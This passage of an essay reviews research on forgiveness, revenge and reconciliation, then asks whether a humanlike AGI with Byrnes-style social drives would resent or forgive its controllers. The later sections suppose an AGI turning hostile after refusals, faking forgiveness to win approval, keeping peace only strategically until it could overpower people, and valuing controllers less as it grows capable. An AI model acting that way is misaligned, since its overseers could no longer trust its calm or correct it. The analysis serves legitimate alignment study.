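Primatologists also have difficulty telling whether a victim that approaches its attacker fears another attack or wants its grooming partner back. Preuschoft and colleagues call friendly contact after a fight appeasement if the victim starts it and reassurance if the aggressor does, but the standard method counts both as reconciliation. Preuschoft's team did not consider which animal had been the aggressor in their own analysis, so their 41% conciliatory tendency could include a good deal of appeasement. Even knowing which animal moved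 first wouldn't reveal the victim's motive.

A person who depends on the offender can have either motive too. In the illustrative rule for the worth of a relationship, 20 more dealings with Martin leave Ruth 20 worse off if he steals her work in 40% of them. She should leave if she would lose nothing by leaving. But if leaving means months without a salary, which costs her 50, she does better to stay, and to be pleasant as well if a quarrel would get her dismissed. The table shows how often Martin could steal from her before she would gain by leaving.

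| Cost to Ruth of leaving | Martin can steal in up to |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% of dealings |
| 10 | 35% of dealings |
| 50 | 55% of dealings |

Ruth's friendliness may therefore show only that her other options are worse. Martin also has less reason to behave well, because the harder it would be for her to leave, the more he can take from her before she does.

Some evidence suggests that rank restrains revenge at work. In *How Employees Respond to Personal Offense*, Aquino and Tripp surveyed 141 employees of a government agency. Victims who blamed someone sought revenge more often when the offender ranked below them, but also when they themselves were low in the hierarchy. Both findings could be true if junior staff have more unresolved grievances but mostly act on them when they can safely hurt the offender. A later study by Aquino, Tripp and Bies, *Getting Even or Moving On?*, found that outranking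 the offender increased revenge only where employees thought their organisation's procedures were unfair. People who trust the complaints procedure may have less need to consider whether they are powerful enough to retaliate.

Asking Ruth whether she has forgiven Martin won't settle the matter if she fears he will hear her answer. A confidential interview would be better, particularly if the interviewer asked how she would feel about his next presentation failing. Her response to new thefts is also evidence, because a person who has forgiven an old wrong can still object to a new one, but will probably let it pass if she is merely submitting.

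The best test would be to remove Martin's power to punish Ruth and see whether she stays friendly. The company could give her appraisals to another manager and keep the two of them on the same projects. If Martin left the company instead, he would also stop being useful to her, and real goodwill might fade for that reason. If she turned cold as soon as he could no longer harm her career, her warmth was probably submission. But forgiveness and submission can occur together, and Ruth might have forgiven Martin and still be afraid of him.

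A victim's goodwill towards a violent partner can be hard to interpret. Tsang and Stanford (2007), in *Forgiveness for intimate partner violence*, surveyed 132 women whose partners had been convicted of violence against them, along with 75 of the men, as the men entered a court-ordered programme. On five-point scales, the women averaged 3.96 for goodwill towards their partners and 1.74 for revenge. Women whose partners had more dominant personalities reported more goodwill (a correlation of 0.39 across 63 couples). Goodwill was not clearly related to how far a woman held her partner responsible for the violence.

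Submission could produce this pattern, and some women may have exaggerated their goodwill to protect their partners from further punishment. But women with dominant partners also reported feeling more compassion and tenderness towards them, which statistically accounted for the extra goodwill. Fear alone doesn't obviously explain this compassion and tenderness. Tsang and Stanford suspect that controlling, charismatic men are better at winning sympathy, though they acknowledge forgiving women may instead be drawn to dominant men. Some of these women may have sincerely forgiven men who had done little to deserve it, and their goodwill isn't evidence that the men had become safer to live with.

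### Partners who keep offending

The psychologist James McNulty argues that sincere forgiveness can prolong the harm, because it removes the anger, criticism and loneliness that are unpleasant for an offender and so discourage another offence. This is the deterrence argument for revenge, applied to much milder penalties.

In McNulty's *Forgiveness increases the likelihood of subsequent partner transgressions in marriage* (2010), newlyweds kept a seven-day diary of whether their partner had behaved badly and whether they had forgiven it. They were more likely to report bad behaviour on days after they had forgiven their partner than on days after they had not. Holmes and Macmillan, in *Marriage Psychology*, an article from McNulty's university at the time, say they were almost twice as likely to do so. The diaries don't prove that forgiveness was the cause, because couples who are still quarrelling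 about yesterday may avoid each other and so have fewer chances to offend again.

McNulty also followed 72 newlywed couples in Ohio for four years, for *The dark side of forgiveness* (2011). Each spouse reported how readily they expressed forgiveness and how psychologically and physically aggressive they were towards their partner. Aggression towards the less forgiving spouses declined, while aggression towards the more forgiving ones stayed about the same.

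Robert Enright and Richard Fitzgibbons criticise this study in the International Forgiveness Institute's *Shedding Light on "The Dark Side of Forgiveness"*. McNulty measured forgiveness with five imaginary incidents, such as a spouse forgetting to post an important package, and only one, a suspected affair, was serious. He also didn't define "forgive" for participants. High scorers may have been excusing or condoning their partners' behaviour rather than forgiving it, which could leave them open to more of it. Enright designs forgiveness programmes and has an interest in defending them, but the criticism is reasonable. It does less to rebut McNulty's explanation, which concerns what the offender experiences. A husband whose wife shows no anger after he shouts at her may learn that shouting is safe, whether she has forgiven him, excused him or given up.

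Later work suggests that the effect depends on the offender. McNulty and Russell report a survey, an experiment, a four-year study and a two-week diary study in *Forgive and Forget, or Forgive and Regret?* (2016). In all four, agreeable people offended less when their partner was forgiving, while disagreeable people offended more. Perhaps agreeable people feel obliged to deserve the forgiveness, while disagreeable people mainly notice that offending had no bad consequences for them. The finding explains how forgiveness can repair one marriage and make another worse. It also suggests that victims of habitual offenders may be hurt more often if they forgive.

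Some victims forgive without suffering further harm. *Understanding the Relationship Between State Forgiveness and Psychological Wellbeing*, an interview study, includes two women who had experienced domestic violence. One said she was now much happier in her marriage. The other forgave her husband but divorced him, and found that he then behaved better towards her and their children. A third participant kept forgiving his father for continuing offences but spent less time with him. The study is too small to show what usually happens, but two of these three participants had reduced the offender's opportunities to hurt them.

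Ruth could likewise forgive Martin for the first theft and still report the next one. But because she is his subordinate, reporting him may harm her more than it harms him.

### Self-respect when nobody makes amends

A victim who forgives too readily may also think less of herself. *The Doormat Effect* (Luchies, Finkel and colleagues, 2010) predicted that forgiving an offender who seems valuable and safe would raise a victim's self-respect and self-concept clarity (a clear and stable sense of who one is), and that forgiving any other offender would lower them.

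In one experiment, 247 students imagined that a romantic partner had told a mutual friend one of the student's intimate secrets. In some versions, the partner admitted the mistake, apologised and tried hard to make up for it. In others, the partner did nothing. Students also read whether they had decided to forgive the partner, then rated how much they would respect themselves, from 1 to 7.

| | Partner made amends | Partner made no amends |
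|---|---|---|
| Student forgave | 4.65 | 3.34 |
| Student did not forgive | 4.30 | 4.50 |

Forgiving a partner who had not made amends lowered expected self-respect by more than a point. The small gain from forgiving a partner who had made amends was not statistically significant.

People may be poor at predicting how they would feel, so another experiment used real offences. Forty-four students described something hurtful that a friend, relative or partner had done, then took a reaction-time test that supposedly detected whether they had forgiven it. The researchers chose the result at random. They also told each student, also at random, that the offender had made stronger or weaker amends than most offenders. Among students who believed the amends were weak, those told that they had "largely forgiven" the offender rated their sense of who they were at 5.40 out of 9, compared with 7.45 for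 those told that they had not. The effect on self-respect was not significant.

The other two studies followed couples over time. Among newlyweds who were inclined to forgive, self-respect fell over about five years if their spouse was disagreeable and tended to rise if their spouse was agreeable. Among less forgiving newlyweds, the spouse's personality made no clear difference. But the researchers measured self-respect with a single statement, "I wish I could have more respect for myself". The 72 Ohio couples also seem to be the same ones as in McNulty's study of aggression, so the two results don't independently confirm each other. In the last study, 58 students reported every two weeks for six months on upsetting things their partner had done. After very distressing offences, forgiveness was associated with a clearer sense of self if the partner had made strong amends. If the amends were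 weak, forgiveness was associated with slightly lower self-respect and a slightly less clear sense of self, but neither of these two links was significant.

When Luchies and colleagues pooled the two experiments and the six-month study, each standard deviation of forgiveness lowered self-respect by 0.21 standard deviations after weak amends and raised it by 0.14 after strong amends. The loss comes mainly from the experiments, in which students imagined an offence or received false test results. It is reasonable to believe that forgiving an unrepentant partner can damage self-respect, but the pooled figure makes the evidence from daily life look stronger than it is. All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers think that people who regard unconditional forgiveness as a religious virtue, or whose cultures put more weight on social harmony, might respect themselves more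 for forgiving.

McNulty found a similar pattern in marital satisfaction in 2008. Forgiving spouses stayed more satisfied than unforgiving ones if their partner rarely behaved badly, but their satisfaction fell faster if the partner often did. Luchies and colleagues point out that a victim could lose self-respect by forgiving while saving the relationship, and that no study had compared the loss with the gain.

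### What each side needs from the other

Amends may protect self-respect partly because they give the victim some power over what happens next. The psychologists Arie Nadler and Nurit Shnabel make this the centre of their needs-based model of reconciliation. In their view, the victim of an offence feels weak and loses status and control, while the offender risks looking immoral and becoming an outcast. Each can give the other what they lack. When Martin admits that he wronged Ruth, she gains the power to grant or withhold forgiveness. If she shows that she understands him and still accepts him, he can think of himself as a decent person again. Both should then be more willing to reconcile.

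Shnabel and Nadler published four studies of the model in 2008. In one scenario, an employee comes back from leave to find that the colleague who filled in has been given the job permanently. Participants imagined being one of the two and then received a message from the other. Those in the victim's position became more willing to reconcile after a message that stressed their competence and standing, while those in the offender's position responded better to one that expressed acceptance.

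In 2009, they and other colleagues extended the model to groups. Jewish and Arab Israelis read messages about the killing of Arab villagers by Israeli border police at Kafr Qasim in 1956, and Germans and Jews read messages about the Holocaust. Members of the victimised group again responded more favourably to messages that strengthened their group's position, while members of the perpetrating group responded more favourably to messages of acceptance.

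These experiments are good evidence that the same message can help one side and do little for the other. They are much weaker evidence about lasting repair, because participants only read a message and rated their attitudes. The messages also changed people's sense of power but not their actual power. Martin could tell Ruth that she is the best analyst in the company and that the team would collapse without her. That might make her feel stronger and more willing to make peace, but he could still take her next analysis.

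Inequality can also make the exchange one-sided. Martin wants to feel like a decent manager and person, and Ruth has a strong reason to reassure him because his mood affects her appraisal, but he has no comparable reason to give up control. He may well get the acceptance he needs and sincerely believe they have reconciled, even though she has gained nothing.

### When harmony hides injustice

Tamar Saguy, Nicole Tausch, John Dovidio and Felicia Pratto raised a similar objection about groups in a 2009 paper on the "irony of harmony". They argued that friendly contact, which psychologists had long recommended to reduce hostility between groups, can also make a disadvantaged group expect fair treatment that it won't get, and so weaken its demand for change.

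In one experiment, researchers divided students into two groups and gave one group the power to share out extra course credits between them. Before it did so, the groups met and talked about either what they had in common or their differences. Members of the powerless group expected a fairer division after talking about what they had in common, but the powerful group favoured itself about as much after either conversation.

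Contact had made the powerless group think they were less likely to be exploited, without reducing the actual risk, so a pleasant conversation might lead people to forgive too early.

Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those who had more positive contact with Jews felt warmer towards them and saw them as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer supported social change less. The survey can't show which came first. Arabs who had friendlier dealings with Jews may also have been treated better, and so had less to complain about.

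In 2020, Hässler and colleagues tested the link between contact and support for social change on a much larger scale, with almost 13,000 people in 69 countries. More contact with the other group generally went with less support for change among ethnic minorities and among sexual and gender minorities, but with more support among majorities. The results varied considerably with how the researchers measured contact and support. In both minorities and majorities, people with more contact were more willing to work with the other group for equality. Friendly contact may therefore weaken a disadvantaged group's own drive for change but win it allies among the people with power. Which effect matters more probably depends on whether those allies act.

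The strongest reply to Saguy's objection is that an unfair peace may still be much better than fighting. People killed in a war can't benefit from a just settlement that might follow it. Refusing peace doesn't by itself produce fairness, and the weaker side usually suffers more from continued violence. A settlement can also allow reforms that neither side would consider while its members were dying.

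In Northern Ireland, for example, the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 ended most of the killing in a conflict in which about 3,500 people had died. Many Catholics still distrusted the police, and in 2001 only about 8% of officers were Catholic. A new police service then took half of its recruits from the Catholic community, and by 2011 about 30% of its officers were Catholic. Far fewer Catholics would probably have joined while the Irish Republican Army was still systematically killing officers.

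But the agreement set up an independent commission on policing and required unionists and nationalists to share power, so Catholics could press for change after the violence stopped rather than depend on the stronger side's goodwill. A ceasefire without these terms could have reduced the violence without giving them more influence. The reply therefore works best for settlements that let the weaker side keep making demands.

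### What a stronger offender would have to change

If Martin remains Ruth's manager, he first has to stop stealing her work. If he apologizes while the thefts continue, he is asking her to forgive a harm she can expect to suffer again next month. He also has to undo what he can, for instance by telling senior managers which earlier analyses were hers.

He should do this before Ruth has to ask. Luchies and colleagues don't know whether requested amends protect a victim's self-respect as well as volunteered ones, and they suspect that victims may see requested amends as a way to pacify them. Ruth has even more reason to be suspicious, because she can hardly refuse an apology from the person who writes her appraisal.

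An apology is also weaker evidence of sincerity when it comes from someone with power over the person he wronged. Martin risks little by admitting the thefts to Ruth, who is afraid to repeat what he said. He could best show he is sincere by giving up some of the power that made the thefts safe for him. He could hand her appraisals to another manager, put her name on her files where he can't remove it, and agree in writing to support her if she wants to transfer. A manager who planned to go on stealing would have good reason to avoid these steps. They would also protect Ruth if Martin later changed his mind, which remorse alone can't do.

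Somebody other than Martin should also be able to judge Ruth's complaints. Tripp, Bies and Aquino, in *A Vigilante Model of Justice*, argue that forgiveness at work is much less likely without justice, which can come from the victim's revenge, the organisation's punishment or the offender's repentance. Ruth can't safely take revenge, and if the company always sides with managers, she has only Martin's repentance to rely on. A fair procedure would let her complain without having to trust him.

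Finally, Martin has to accept that she may not forgive him. If he punishes her for staying cool towards him, she will act friendly whether or not she means it, and no one will be able to tell whether her grievance has ended. Once she can withhold forgiveness without losing anything, her warmth becomes much better evidence that she has forgiven him.

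## Whether a humanlike AGI would have grievance and repair mechanisms

Ruth can resent Martin, and forgive him if he changes, because she is human. An AGI would not necessarily be able to do either, even if it were very capable. It might treat the theft of its work as just another fact about the world. Its ability to resent the people who run it, and to stop resenting them, would depend on the motives its designers gave it.

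Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, has tried to work out how designers could give versions of human social drives to a "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AGI that would learn by algorithms similar to the brain's. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits that make eating pleasant when we are hungry and make injuries hurt.

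These inborn drives work like the reward function in reinforcement learning, which scores what happens so that an AI system learns to do whatever raises the score. Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that programmers could put any reward function they wanted into a brain-like AGI's source code. He thinks this choice is by far their best opportunity to influence what the AGI comes to want.

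### Four social rewards

It is hard to see how an inborn circuit could respond to something as complicated as a colleague's opinion. The steering subsystem contains no concept of Martin or of market analyses, because Ruth learned those during her life. Byrnes proposes this sequence:

1. Inborn detectors respond to signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or eye contact.
2. Learned predictors let the same response occur when the person is only in Ruth's thoughts.
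3. The response briefly turns her attention away from her own bodily feelings. Any feeling that her model of the world represents at that moment is therefore probably one that the other person seems to have.
4. The steering subsystem treats this as a sign that the other person is pleased or displeased, and produces a reward or a penalty.

An inner variable that Byrnes calls the friend–enemy parameter determines whether Martin's pleasure is a reward or a penalty for Ruth. When it is positive, she feels that she and Martin are on the same side, and his pleasure feels good. When it is mildly negative, she hates him, so his pleasure feels bad and his suffering feels good. When it is extremely negative, she wants to attack him at once. The strength of the reaction also depends on how much seems at stake, so most people react more strongly to their boss's mood than to a neighbour's.

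In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes four rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

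The ill will in a grievance would come from the two hostile rewards, but the belief that someone has done wrong would have to come from the learning subsystem.

This account is a hypothesis about people as well as a design for machines. Byrnes calls his examples of social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best, and he doesn't know which neurons would carry the friend–enemy parameter. In one experiment he cites, rats freed other rats from restraints only if they felt friendly towards them, which shows that helping can depend on something like friendship. He had found no evidence either way on whether rats plan to harm rats they hate.

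### How a friend becomes an enemy, and the way back

Byrnes gives the example of two sisters. Alice wants pizza, Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to choose one. By arguing for sushi, Beth makes Alice's evening worse, and Alice's brain moves Beth away from "friend" and towards "enemy". If this goes far enough, Alice becomes visibly angry and wants to punish Beth. Byrnes says he hasn't worked through the mechanism in detail.

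Beth has done nothing wrong, so in this account hostility can begin before anyone is to blame. An AGI with the same mechanism might turn against its controllers (the people able to restrict, change or shut it down) just because they refused a request, even if they had good reasons. It might then find grounds for blaming them. Byrnes doesn't apply the example to AGI, so this is an inference.

He does suggest a way the parameter could rise. If thinking about someone coincides with something good, such as getting food when hungry, that person probably moves a little towards "friend", though he expects this to be one influence among many. Byrnes also argues in *Social drives 1* that people learn from experience whom to count as a friend, and that they look for someone who is moved by their suffering and drops everything to help. So Martin might regain his standing with Ruth by doing her some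 good, or by being visibly upset about what he did to her and going to some trouble to put it right. That would fit the evidence on costly apologies, although Byrnes is explaining how people sort friends from enemies, not how they forgive.

A simple rule, which is an illustration and not part of Byrnes's account, shows how much recovery could depend on details. Suppose the parameter runs from −1 to +1 and moves a fifth of the way towards −1 after each bad dealing. Ruth's parameter for Martin starts at 0.5, and two thefts lower it to 0.2 and then to −0.04, just on the enemy side. The table shows how many good dealings it would take to return it to at least 0.5.

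| Effect of each good dealing | Good dealings needed |
|---|---|
| Moves a fifth of the way towards +1 | 4 |
| Moves a fiftieth of the way towards +1 | 37 |
| None | She never recovers |

All three versions of Ruth would react to the thefts the same way, so an engineer who copied only her reaction to harm could easily miss how they differ.

The rule also does nothing while Ruth avoids Martin, because it changes the parameter only when they deal with each other. Human ill will usually declines over weeks and months, and it isn't clear that Byrnes's mechanism would produce this decline without contact. In his example of fear of spiders, a predictor learns while a person is looking at a spider but not while the person is remembering one. If the friend–enemy parameter works the same way, going over an old quarrel wouldn't reduce the hostility. The diary studies of forgiveness don't settle whether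 human ill will declines without contact, because many participants presumably kept seeing the friend or partner who had hurt them.

Byrnes also doubts that anyone can feel friendly and hostile toward the same person at the same moment. He thinks people switch rapidly between the two, depending on which side of the person they have in mind. Ruth might feel friendly when she thinks of Martin's skill with models and hostile when she thinks of the stolen slides. This would help explain how a message from an offender can revive a grudge that seemed to be over. It also means an AGI could appear to have forgiven its controllers in one conversation and not in the next.

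### The argument for transfer

The reason to expect a humanlike AGI to forgive is that people do:

1. People have mechanisms that can end grievances.
2. These mechanisms rest on innate drives.
3. A humanlike AGI would have the same drives.
4. So a humanlike AGI could forgive.

The first premise is the safest. Experiments and diary studies both show victims becoming more forgiving, though some people hold grudges for decades.

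Reconciliation is probably partly inherited and partly learned. Monkeys and apes reconcile, so some of the mechanisms are probably older than human culture. But young rhesus macaques reconciled more after living with stumptail macaques, so experience matters even in monkeys. Human forgiveness probably depends more on learning, because it involves a judgement about right and wrong.

Byrnes's account suggests one way people could learn to forgive. Approval Reward makes us want to be what our friends and idols admire. If Ruth's friends admire people who forgive, she may start to forgive and take pride in it, even if the only innate part is the wish for approval. Among friends who admired toughness, the same drive could teach her to avenge every slight. Byrnes gives a similar example, in which a woman gets angry at someone for breaking a rule partly because her anger shows an admired friend where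 she stands. So even if forgiveness requires these drives, an AGI could have all of them and still not forgive.

Another drawback of learning through approval is that an AGI would probably learn to seem forgiving before it learned to forgive. Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that this would probably happen with honesty, because the person giving approval reacts to the impression the AGI makes. He doesn't discuss forgiveness, but the same reasoning should apply, because controllers who praise an AGI for taking a setback well are rewarding calm behaviour, whether or not it still resents the setback.

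Byrnes prefers traits that develop from something the AGI already enjoys or dislikes. He thinks his own scruples about honesty developed from an innate dislike of being confused. A forgiving character might similarly develop from a dislike of being in conflict with people, but this is a guess.

The third premise is the weakest, because any copy of human instincts is likely to be partial. Byrnes doesn't want to copy them slavishly. He thinks loneliness, love, play and the wish to be feared each have their own circuits, and he sees basically no use for them in making AGI safe. But some of them may help end quarrels. A person who misses a friend has a reason to call them, and if loneliness provides much of the motive for making peace, an AGI without it might never be the first to try.

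Designers could also leave out some of the relevant circuitry by accident. Byrnes suggests we may realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour, but forgiveness might depend on the rest. The detectors that recognise other people could also fail. In humans, they respond to faces and voices, so an AGI that received only typed orders might not react to its controllers as people.

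Even if all three premises were roughly true, relying on the conclusion would be risky. Byrnes points out that if an AGI fell within the human range in every respect, we could predict its behaviour by looking at people. But it will have a different body (or none), upbringing and speed of thought, so safety would require a detailed understanding of how drives and experience combine, which nobody has. The transfer argument does show that an AGI with human social drives is more likely to be able to forgive than one without them. It applies equally to the ability to hold a grievance, so designers who copy the drives should expect some grievance as well as some forgiveness.

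### Does someone have to build resentment in?

In *Does a parental model work for having A.I. that can be trusted?*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that AIs can't feel resentment or gratitude because "they're not wired for it". An AI might notice unfair treatment, but it wouldn't respond as a human would. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, quotes his explanation that people evolved emotions to "detect exploitation, resent exploitation" and rebel against the tribal chief, an evolutionary history that AIs don't share.

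In 2001, Yudkowsky imagined someone punching an AI on the nose. A very simple AI might decide not to stand in that spot again. A cleverer one might work out that the person meant to hit it, and ask the person to stop wanting to. Hitting back would not be obvious, since hurting a human does nothing in itself to help the AI. To see a reason for it, the AI would have to realise that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Humans retaliate without working this out, because evolution built the response into them.

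Yudkowsky later compared such responses to an animal's winter coat. An animal that grows thicker fur in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one whose fur is always thick, because it must also sense the cold and link that sense to fur growth. Likewise, an AI that hated its programmers for giving it low status would need machinery for detecting low status and responding with hatred. Yudkowsky asked whether programmers would really write that code line by line. He thought it would be easier to make an AI nice unconditionally than to make it nice only if people treated it well. Byrnes quotes the passage to explain why raising an AGI in a loving family wouldn't be enough.

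Yudkowsky is right that intelligence alone gives an AI no reason to resent anyone, but the same reasoning applies to forgiveness. An AI that somehow acquired resentment wouldn't automatically acquire a way of getting over it, because forgiveness is also a conditional response.

Yudkowsky's question about writing the code line by line is less persuasive for a humanlike AGI. A programmer wouldn't need to write separate rules for low status, broken promises or stolen credit. They could install a friend–enemy parameter that falls when someone makes things worse for the AGI, and the AGI would learn which people and events do that. The result might look a lot like resentment even if the programmer had never thought about resentment. Yudkowsky and Byrnes therefore disagree less than it seems, because Yudkowsky denies that AIs in general would resent people, and a humanlike AGI by definition has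 built-in drives modelled on ours.

Jilk and colleagues took a more favourable view of humanlike design in 2017. They argued that if an AGI imitates the essential computations of human thought, it is appropriate, and even crucial, to reason about it from how people behave. They also suggested that drives promoting social interaction may be essential for such a system's intelligence to develop. If so, designers couldn't avoid the risk of resentment by leaving out social drives, though a drive to interact with people needn't include a drive to hurt them.

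The same paper suggests giving the AGI the drives first and then raising it in a caring human family, which avoids Yudkowsky's objection to relying on upbringing alone. Jilk later argued in *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself* that AGI should be humanlike throughout and raised much like a child. A good childhood may well make an AGI more forgiving, though many people raised in loving families still hold grudges.

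### Three possible designs

How an AGI treats someone who has wronged it would depend on its welfare tradeoff ratio, the weight f it gives that person's welfare relative to its own. Suppose it could make the person lose 10 without anyone ever finding out. The table shows the total value of the act to the AGI (its own gain or loss minus 10f), and the AGI goes ahead if the total is positive. Like the previous rule, this is an illustration and not Byrnes's own model.

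| How the AGI regards the person | f | The act gains the AGI 1 | The act costs the AGI 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.5 | −4 | −7 |
| Stranger | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Enemy | −0.5 | +6 | +3 |

The AGI harms a stranger when it gains from doing so, and it harms an enemy even when the AGI itself ends up worse off. It leaves a friend alone in either case.

A full copy of human social drives would allow f to fall below zero and to rise again. Such an AGI might want revenge after bad treatment and might forgive someone who made amends. The main advantage of copying these drives is that we have a lot of experience with humanlike minds, though much of it is discouraging. The human balance between revenge and forgiveness also evolved among people who needed one another and were roughly equal in strength, and an AGI's relationship with its controllers could be very different. Byrnes doesn't want an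 AGI to have human bloodlust or status-seeking.

Byrnes favours a second design, which leaves out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. The simplest method would be to keep the friend–enemy parameter always positive. He isn't worried that such an AGI would fail to stand up to bullies. It could care about the victims and reason about how to stop the bully, without wanting the bully to suffer.

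*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests in a footnote that an AGI might need a little spite, perhaps only temporarily during training, unless designers can find a workaround. Sympathy works partly by briefly simulating what another person feels, so an AGI that lacked a major human emotion might simulate people badly.

Either exception would leave some room for grievances. If the AGI felt spite only during training, it might still have hostile wishes towards particular people afterwards. Byrnes thinks people promptly unlearn desires that no longer predict a reward, so these wishes should fade if the AGI keeps learning. But they might remain if the designers stopped this learning when they removed the spite.

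An AGI without the hostile rewards could also stop caring about someone without ever hating them. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which people fail to feel sympathy for someone who is suffering:

- They don't pay attention to the person.
- They don't really see them as a person.
- They see them as an enemy.
- They see them as unimportant.
- They believe the person is doing fine.

Fixing the parameter removes only the third. Sympathy Reward also makes a friend's suffering unpleasant to think about, which gives people a motive to look away or persuade themselves that nothing is wrong.

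Byrnes is describing humans, but an AGI with the same reward could presumably do the same. If dealing with its controllers were consistently unpleasant, it might gradually stop attending to how they felt. Suppose f fell from 0.5 to 0.05. The AGI would still count the controllers as friends, but their loss of 10 would now weigh only 0.5, so it would harm them for a gain of 1. A positive f therefore protects people only if it is large enough, at least 0.1 in this example.

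Two things might prevent this. Byrnes thinks people keep paying attention to suffering friends partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, and Approval Reward could have the same effect on an AGI. Controllers who can shut an AGI down are also very important to it, at least while they have that power.

This second kind of AGI would have less to forgive than a person, because it wouldn't form much ill will. It could still judge that its controllers had treated it wrongly and object, much as a clinician can hold a patient responsible without hostility. If it became indifferent, making peace would mean getting it to care again, and research on how apologies reduce the wish for revenge may not help much with that.

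The third design, which nobody would choose, is a faulty copy in which f can fall below zero but can't recover, so the AGI resents people and never stops. This could happen if the designers copied the human reaction to harm but missed whatever reverses it. It could also happen if the AGI avoided anyone it disliked and so never had a good experience with them.

A third cause could be a decision to stop the AGI's gut reactions from changing. According to Byrnes, designers face a dilemma. If they keep updating these reactions from new feedback, the feedback may stop matching what they intended once the world has changed enough. If they stop, the old reactions gradually lose their original meaning. Byrnes thinks stopping the updates is enough to produce things like phobias. If the updates stopped just after the AGI had a bad week with one engineer, it might stay hostile to that engineer, much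 as a person with a phobia stays afraid.

All this is inference, since nobody has built any of these systems, and there is no good way to estimate how likely the fault is. Testers could easily miss it, because an AGI that had met only fair treatment would behave well under all three designs. To tell the designs apart, they would have to treat the AGI badly, make amends, and then see whether its goodwill returned.

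### Making peace without forgiving

An AGI with no social drives could still make peace. Forgiving can benefit a player in repeated games, and an AGI could work this out without feeling anything. If its controllers cancelled a project they had promised it and then apologised, the AGI might accept the apology and go back to work because it needed their computers. It would treat them as strangers in the table's sense, with f at zero.

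Such a peace can last a long time if both sides keep gaining from it. One advantage over a human relationship is that the old wrong matters to the AGI only as evidence of what its controllers will do next, so the AGI won't sacrifice anything for revenge unless it expects the revenge to deter someone. People who had wronged an AGI would be safer with this kind than with a faulty copy of human psychology that couldn't let go of a grievance.

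People would be less safe with an AGI that kept the peace for strategic reasons than with one that had really forgiven them. A strategic peace can end without any new offence, once the AGI would gain by breaking it. Byrnes begins his proposal with a brain-like AGI that pursues its reward with callous indifference to people and lies whenever it helps. If that AGI were merely afraid of getting caught, he warns, it would "just wait until it has a really good plan before crushing you". Goodwill would give it a reason to hold back even when it had such a plan.

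An AGI with social drives could make peace for strategic reasons and come to forgive later. If good dealings move someone towards "friend" on its friend–enemy parameter, cooperation that started as calculation would slowly change how the AGI felt about them. An AGI without anything like this parameter would only change its predictions about the other party, however long the good dealings lasted.

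From the outside, felt forgiveness and strategic peacemaking could look identical for years, as they can in people. Ruth's colleagues can't look inside her head, but if an AGI's designers had written a friend–enemy parameter into its reward function, they could record the parameter's value after every dispute. This would be useful evidence but not proof, because the AGI could also have learned motives that the parameter doesn't capture, and those might lead it to get rid of a controller it liked.

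Studying today's language models can't settle much of this. They learn from human text full of feuds, apologies and reconciliations, so a model can write a convincing message of forgiveness whether or not it has anything like ill will to lose. This also complicates Yudkowsky's early claim, since a system can pick up resentful behaviour from text without anyone building it in. A repeated game could show whether a model resumes cooperating after its partner betrays it once and then behaves well, and whether an apology speeds this up. But the model may simply be following advice about repeated games that it has read. A more informative test would later give the model a safe chance to hurt the former betrayer at some loss to itself, and compare its choice with how it treats a partner who never betrayed it. If it accepted a loss to hurt only the betrayer, that would be evidence of something that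 works like a grudge, though not necessarily of the kind of mechanism Byrnes describes.

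## What would trigger repair in an AGI under human control

Suppose a company has promised its humanlike AGI a year of computing time to finish a study of malaria. After six months, the company sells the remaining time to a customer. It also keeps the AGI off the internet, because nobody knows yet what the AGI would do there. The AGI can resent people and forgive them, and it resents both decisions.

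People tend to forgive an offender who is still valuable to them and seems unlikely to do more harm, especially if the offender made a sacrifice in apologizing. All of these conditions are harder for the company to meet because it can retrain the AGI or shut it down at any time.

### What the AGI gains from people

At first, the AGI needs people for almost everything, including its computers, its data and permission to act on its results. It will need them less as it becomes more capable. In the illustrative rule, N(b − rh), suppose the benefit of each dealing, b, falls from 3 to 0.5 while the size of a new harm, h, stays at 10. The highest risk, r, that the AGI can tolerate then falls from 30% to 5%.

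| Benefit of each dealing (b) | Size of a new harm (h) | Highest tolerable risk | Worth of 20 dealings at a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30% | +40 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5% | −10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | +8 |

The company treats the AGI no worse in the second row than in the first, but the AGI no longer gains by keeping the peace. In the last row, the company does damage just as often but does less each time, which makes the relationship worthwhile again.

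The AGI's dependence on the company could hide this change. Suppose the AGI would lose 50 by leaving, because it has nowhere else to run. With b at 0.5 and 20 dealings to come, it would do better to stay as long as the company harmed it in no more than 30% of them. Once it could run elsewhere without losing anything by leaving, the limit would drop to 5%. Years of patience while it depended on the company would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

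Besides practical help, people can offer their happiness and approval, which a humanlike AGI would also find rewarding. This benefit needn't shrink as the AGI grows more capable. If it were worth 2 per dealing, the AGI could tolerate a 20% risk even if it no longer needed any practical help. This is probably the best reason to expect such an AGI to keep valuing people. But a very powerful AGI might find ways to get approval without treating anyone well.

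### Would goodwill survive a large difference in power?

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether norms and helpfulness would survive an extreme imbalance of power. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he set out both sides as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

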